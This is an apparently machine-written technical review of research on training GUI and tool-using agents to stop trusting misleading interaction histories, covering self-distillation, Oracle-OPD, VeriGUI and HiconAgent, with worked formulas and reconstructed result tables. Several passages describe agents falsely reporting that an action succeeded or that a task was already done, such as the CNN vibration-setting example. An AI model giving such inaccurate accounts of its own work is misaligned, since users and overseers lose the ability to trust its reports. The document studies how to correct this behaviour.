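Warnings and filters don't change the model, so it has the same tendencies at its next step. Yakovleva and colleagues instead fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-32B in two stages. The first stage trained it to compare the cursor with the target on a single screenshot. The second trained it to act the same way with its trace in view as it would without it. On the single-click tasks with the trace shown, its success rate rose from 0.86–0.87 to 0.94–0.95.

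Stage 2 and Oracle-OPD, a training method for text agents, both deal directly with the misleading trace. VeriGUI instead trains a phone agent to check whether its last action worked, and HiconAgent trains one to use its history better by varying the history's length.

### A teacher with better input

Both stages use self-distillation, in which a model (the student) learns to match the outputs of a copy of itself (the teacher) that has better input. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2024), the teacher has a document in its prompt, and the student learns to answer questions about the document without seeing it. The two are the same network, except that the student has a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and training changes only those weights.

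At each position in an answer, both models read the same text so far and assign a probability to every possible next token. If P is the teacher's set of probabilities and Q is the student's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

The sum runs over all tokens v. The result is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. Training averages this result over the answer's tokens and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average.

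Suppose the text so far is "The cursor is" and only two continuations are possible. The teacher gives "beside" a probability of 0.9 and "on" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If training raises the student's probability for "beside" to 0.7, the divergence falls to about 0.12.

Ordinary fine-tuning on fixed answers would train the student to put all its probability on one token at each position, even where other wordings are just as good. Kujanpää and colleagues argue that this disturbs what the model already knows, and that training then needs many more examples for the disturbances to average out. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities can leave its own unchanged wherever the teacher's extra information makes no difference.

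Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to text agents in *Memento No More*, training them to use tools without long instructions in their prompts. They removed each section of the instructions from the student's prompt with probability 0.9, rather than always removing every section, so that the student would keep paying attention to its prompt. Yakovleva and colleagues adopted the same rate.

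### Stage 1: choosing between a move and a click

Each training example in stage 1 has a task, a short version of the behavioral guidance and one screenshot. The distance between the cursor and the target varies across examples. The teacher's prompt also contains the correct action and the exact coordinates of the cursor and the target, which the student has to work out from the screenshot.

On separate test examples, the model's accuracy in choosing between moving and clicking rose from 0.79 to 0.94. The teacher, which had the answer in its prompt, scored 0.99.

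The score of 0.94 is hard to interpret without knowing how often moving and clicking were each the right answer. In Pärssinen's version of this test, only about 4% of cursors were on the target, so a model that always chose to move would have scored about 0.96. If the paper's examples have a similar mix, the improvement shows that the model stopped clicking too readily, but not that it compares the cursor with the target.

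The benchmark results show the effect on whole tasks. The table gives success rates for the simplified and the human-like wording:

| Interaction trace | Behavioral guidance | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Present | 0.94, 0.94 | Not reported |
| Shown | Present | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| Shown | Absent | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.95, 0.94 |

With the guidance present, showing the trace lowered the stage 1 model's score by one to three points, compared with four or five before training. But with the trace shown, the model recovered from 0.0% of its missed first moves (95% confidence interval 0.0% to 2.0%), which is too close to the untrained model's 1.9% to count as a decline. Practice on single screenshots evidently didn't teach the model to check its own moves when its input included a trace.

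### Stage 2: hiding the trace from the teacher

For stage 2, Yakovleva and colleagues used the stage 1 model as the teacher. It carried out single-click tasks in the browser with its trace hidden and the guidance in its prompt. The student was trained to produce the teacher's outputs from the same screenshots, but with the trace added and all the guidance removed except minimal formatting instructions.

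At step two of the language-link example, the two inputs would look like this:

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Cursor 15 pixels to the left of the link | The same |
| Interaction trace | Hidden | "I move the cursor to the link", then mouse_move(1165, 30) |
| Behavioral guidance | Present | Absent |
| Output | "The cursor is beside the link, so I move it right." | Learns to match the teacher's |

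The student's trace points to a click, but the teacher outputs a different action, so the student has to use the screenshot to match the teacher.

After stage 2, the agent corrected 35.0% of its missed first moves with the trace shown (28.1% to 42.4%). It now checked the screen without being told to, and did at least as well without that guidance as with it. The same guidance had barely helped the untrained model.

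### Fewer misses, then more corrections

We can again estimate the number of missed first moves from the confidence intervals. If an agent corrects none of n misses, the upper end of the interval is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

This comes to 2.0% when n is about 180. For stage 2, 63 corrections in 180 misses would give a rate of 35.0% and match the published interval. So the agent seems to have missed about as often after stage 2 as after stage 1.

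The table puts these estimates beside the earlier reconstruction for the untrained model. All the figures are for the human-like wording with the trace and guidance present, and they assume that the software excluded none of the 2,150 runs:

| | Untrained | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move off the target | 285 | 180 | 180 |
| Misses later corrected | 5 | 0 | 63 |
| Misses that end in failure | 280 | 180 | 117 |
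| Success rate these counts imply | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Success rate in the paper | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The last two rows differ by a point at most, so there can be few failures of other kinds. We infer that stage 1 improved the model's aim and removed about 100 misses, and that stage 2 did not change its aim but gained almost all of its three points by correcting misses. A direct count could change the details.

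With the trace hidden, the stage 1 model should still miss about 8.4% of its first moves, because the trace is empty at that point anyway. It succeeds in 94% of runs, so the formula used for the untrained model gives a recovery rate of about 28%. The one-point interval around the 94% puts the recovery rate between 16% and 40%, a range that includes the student's 35% with the trace shown. Stage 2 therefore probably let the model use, with its trace in view, an ability to correct misses that it already had with the trace hidden.

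Stage 2 also gave the model browser practice that stage 1 did not include, and Yakovleva and colleagues did not separate the effect of this practice from that of training with the trace shown. They could have trained another student on the same runs with the trace hidden from it too, then tested it with the trace shown. If that student also corrected a third of its misses, practice alone would have been enough to produce the improvement.

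About two-thirds of the misses still ended in a wrong click. The paper doesn't break these down, but the teacher seems to have left a similar share uncorrected, so a student trained to copy it would have had no examples of how to correct them.

### When the teacher needs the history

The teacher's output in stage 2 depends on the screen and the task but not on the trace, so a student that matched it perfectly would give the same output whatever the trace contained. The training therefore rewards the student for ignoring its history entirely, which is harmless in single-click tasks.

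In a long search, a teacher without the history might reopen a result it had already visited, and the student would learn to do the same, even though its input records the earlier visit. Stage 2 would therefore need a different teacher for such tasks. Yakovleva and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and they did not test longer tasks or tasks in which the agent needs its history.

*Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used self-distillation on longer phone tasks but let the teacher keep the history. Its method, GUI-SD-v2, gives the teacher advice that a larger model, Kimi-K3, writes for each step. The method raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B from 40.5% to 67.2% on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks on an emulated phone.

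The advice covers how to choose the next action and what to note down for later steps. After a preparatory training stage, the model completed 49.1% of tasks. Adding only the advice on actions raised this to 61.2%, adding only the advice on notes raised it to 56.0%, and adding both raised it to 67.2%. The agent's notes form the history for its later steps, so better notes could plausibly make that history more useful.

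But the agent writes each note before it sees the result of its action. Kimi-K3 does see the next screen when it advises the teacher, so the student learns to predict a result that it can't yet observe. In the language-link example, the agent would most likely write that the cursor is now on the link. The researchers did not measure how often the notes were false or test whether hiding them would have helped.

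Advice has a limited effect if the teacher model doesn't follow it. With advice in its prompt at every step, the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B completed only 50.0% of tasks. The preparatory stage, which trained it to use such advice, raised this to 62.9%.

### A teacher that sees only reliable facts

Oracle-OPD gives the teacher an accurate summary instead of the history. *When History Lies* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) develops the method for text agents that handle airline bookings and retail orders. At each decision, the agent must either call a tool with the right arguments or reply to the customer.

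They first built a benchmark, ContextPollute-Bench, in which each decision comes with three versions of the history:

- The original version is the conversation as recorded.
- The polluted version adds a misleading exchange, such as a failed call that uses the argument name paymentId when the tool expects payment_id.
- The oracle version replaces the history with a summary of the reliable facts.

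The customer's latest request, the available tools and the correct next action are the same in all three versions. This is a cleaner comparison than one between hiding and showing a whole trace, because the polluted version keeps all the information the agent needs.

On Qwen3-1.7B, the added exchange turned 32.1% of the decisions that had been correct with the original history into wrong ones. Any change to the input could have caused some of these errors, since Wu and colleagues did not test a harmless exchange of the same length. But the model also copied specific errors. When the misleading call wrote a value in a different format, the model used that format in 65.8% of cases.

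The main measure is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the two kinds of decision:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of required calls made fully correctly) + ½ (share of other cases in which the agent makes no call)

The untrained model scored 0.47 with the polluted history, slightly below the 0.5 that an agent would score by never calling a tool. It scored 0.67 with the original history and 0.75 with the summary. Telling the model to ignore failed or irrelevant history raised its score with the polluted history only to 0.48. The behavioral guidance had similarly hardly helped the click agent.

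In training, the student reads the polluted history x_p and writes a response y. The teacher reads the oracle summary x_o and gives its own probabilities for each next token of the student's response. The objective is to minimize

L = E [ (1/|y|) Σₜ D(Sₜ‖Tₜ) ]

where Sₜ is the student's set of probabilities at token t, given x_p and the response so far, and Tₜ is the teacher's, given x_o and the same partial response. E is the average over examples and responses, and |y| is the number of tokens in the response.

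This method differs from that of Kujanpää and colleagues in two ways. First, the student's probabilities come first in the divergence, which penalizes the student most heavily for favoring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. Second, the student writes the text it trains on. If the history leads it down a wrong path, it learns from the teacher's probabilities how to continue from there. In stage 2 of the click training, the student instead learned from outputs the teacher had written.

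The table compares Oracle-OPD with simpler kinds of training, all on Qwen3-1.7B with the polluted history:

| Training | What the teacher reads | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.47 |
| Correct answers alone | No teacher | 0.66 |
| Answers written by the teacher | Summary | 0.82 |
| Teacher's probabilities on the correct answers | Summary | 0.85 |
| Teacher's probabilities on the student's responses | Original history | 0.76 |
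| Teacher's probabilities on the student's responses (Oracle-OPD) | Summary | 0.87 |

Giving the teacher the summary instead of the original history raised the result from 0.76 to 0.87, even though the original history contained no misleading exchange. Training the student on its own responses added only about two points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.0).

Training on correct answers alone made the small model call tools too rarely. It avoided nearly all unnecessary calls but made only 34% of the required calls correctly, down from 58% before training. With tools that had never been the right choice in training, its share of correct calls fell from 62% to 25%, whereas Oracle-OPD raised it to 74%.

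This weakness largely disappeared in a larger model. Qwen3-8B reached 0.92 when trained with correct answers alone and 0.91 when trained through Oracle-OPD with an ordinary teacher. Oracle-OPD did better, at 0.93, only when the researchers first trained the teacher to use the summaries. The advantage of self-distillation at 1.7 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence that it would help a 32-billion-parameter click agent.

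Oracle-OPD raised the small model's score on the original, unpolluted conversations from 0.67 to 0.85, so the training didn't make the model dependent on finding errors in its history. The model still scored 0.81 when another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had written new misleading exchanges for the test.

The summaries may be better than any an agent could have in practice, because the model that wrote them had the correct next action and could use it to choose which facts to include. Checks removed summaries that named the right tool, but a short list of exactly the relevant facts still makes the decision easier. The method therefore needs training tasks with known answers. The summaries' advantage doesn't invalidate the student's results, since the student never receives a summary.

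A similar teacher for a web agent would keep the useful parts of the history and correct the false ones. On the click benchmark's saved pages, where the target's position is known, a program could generate an accurate line such as "the last move ended 15 pixels to the left of the link". For a longer task, it could add the pages visited and the prices found. Neither paper tests this, and the single-click training used no such summary.

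### Rewarding an accurate check

VeriGUI, a phone agent built by Zhang and colleagues, compares each new screen with the change it expected. It keeps its history during training and learns to check that history. Before choosing an action, it labels the last one SUCCESS or NO_CHANGE. It needs examples of failed actions to learn this.

Zhang and colleagues made such examples from successful recordings. They paired the screen from before an action with a history stating that the agent had already taken an action, usually with slightly wrong coordinates, the wrong type or the wrong target. The screen therefore looks as if the action had no effect. GPT-4o wrote a response to each example, with the verdict NO_CHANGE, a diagnosis and a corrected action. The researchers fine-tuned the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL on a mixture of 70% successes and 30% failures.

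They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

r = a + 0.5e + 0.5v

Here a is 1 for a correct action and −1 for a wrong one. If the action is correct, e measures how closely the agent's prediction of the next screen matches a reference description. The term v depends on the verdict:

- 1 if the verdict is correct
- −0.5 if the agent reports a failure after a successful action
- −2 if the agent reports success after a failed action

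These penalties determine how sure the agent should be before it reports success. If p is the probability that the action worked, the expected reward is p − 2(1 − p) for reporting success and (1 − p) − 0.5p for reporting failure. The two are equal at p = 2/3, so the agent should report success only when p is above 2/3. With equal penalties the threshold would be 1/2, so the unequal penalties mean the agent needs more evidence to report success.

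To test the result, the researchers gave the agent more false histories with unchanged screens. They measured how often it repeated the failed action and how often it recovered by choosing the correct one. These are the percentages for the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Repeats the failed action | Recovers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| Fine-tuning on successes only | 30.4 | 29.7 |
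| Fine-tuning on successes and failures | 26.5 | 45.5 |
| Then reinforcement learning, rewarding actions only | 25.5 | 44.9 |
| Rewarding actions and verdicts | 25.4 | 48.1 |
| Rewarding actions, verdicts and predictions | 24.3 | 51.1 |

Fine-tuning on successes alone made recovery less likely. This is consistent with the model learning to rely on its history from recordings in which every action works. Adding failures to the examples had the largest effect, but only when there were enough. When failures made up 10% of the examples instead of 30%, the recovery rate was 30.3%. Raising their share to 50% gave no improvement over 30%.

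The reward for accurate verdicts added about three points. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with a reward with equal penalties, so the value of the severe penalty for false success is unknown. Even the fully trained model repeated the failed action in almost a quarter of cases.

VeriGUI has an advantage on the test because the failures resemble those it was trained on. On live tasks without artificial failures, the 7-billion-parameter version completed 59.7% of MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, compared with 47.0% for the untrained model. On AndroidWorld, it completed 25.1%, compared with 14.9%. These gains include whatever benefit fine-tuning on phone tasks would bring on its own, so they don't show how much the checks contributed.

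VeriGUI also might not catch the missed mouse move in the language-link example. In its training, a failed action leaves the screen unchanged, but a missed move changes the screen by putting the cursor somewhere new. An agent that had learned to recognize failure by an unchanged screen could see the cursor's new position and report success. A click on an empty part of the page is much more like the failures in its training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their examples leave out failures that change the screen, such as opening the wrong page.

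### Varying the length of the history

*HiconAgent*, the method that trains an agent with and without past screenshots, also varies how many past steps the agent receives. Before training, its researchers gave a model zero, one or two past steps at the same points in recorded phone tasks. The best number varied from point to point, and a shorter history sometimes led to much better actions.

One example closely resembles the false claims of completion in full desktop tasks. The instruction was to turn on breaking-news alerts with vibration in the CNN app. Before training, the model correctly tapped the vibration switch when its input included zero or one past step. With two, it stated that vibration was already on and ended the task. After training, it tapped the switch even with two past steps.

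During training, the model produces eight responses at each point in a recording, using histories of different lengths. The program scores each response by its format and by how well its action matches the recorded one. It then makes the model more likely to give the high-scoring responses when it sees the full two-step history, including those it produced with a shorter history.

As in stage 2 of the click training, a model that sees its history learns from responses it gave without it. Here, though, those responses are scored against others produced with the full history, using the same reward. The responses produced with the history should score higher when it helps, so the model has no general incentive to ignore it. This makes the approach better suited to tasks in which the agent needs its history.

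The number of past steps τ is random, with probability

P(τ) = exp(λτ) / [1 + exp(λ) + exp(2λ)]

At first λ is zero, so the three lengths are equally likely. According to the *HiconAgent* supplement, λ rises to 2 over the first third of training. By then, about 87% of responses use both past steps, 12% use one and fewer than 2% use none.

On AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded phone tasks, the agent chose the right action in 51.0% of steps when it always trained with two past steps. Gradually varying the history length raised this to 52.4%, but keeping the three lengths equally likely throughout training lowered it to 50.5%. With equally likely lengths, the responses with short histories got worse over time because the program updated the model only on the full history.

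On two other datasets, the gradual method added 1.1 and 1.4 points, which are small gains reported without margins of error. The rest of the training method produced a larger improvement.

This test uses recorded demonstrations, so it can't show whether the agent would recover from its own mistakes. To find out whether varied histories protect against trace-driven bias, the researchers would have to add failed actions to the record, as VeriGUI's training does, and count how often the agent corrects them.
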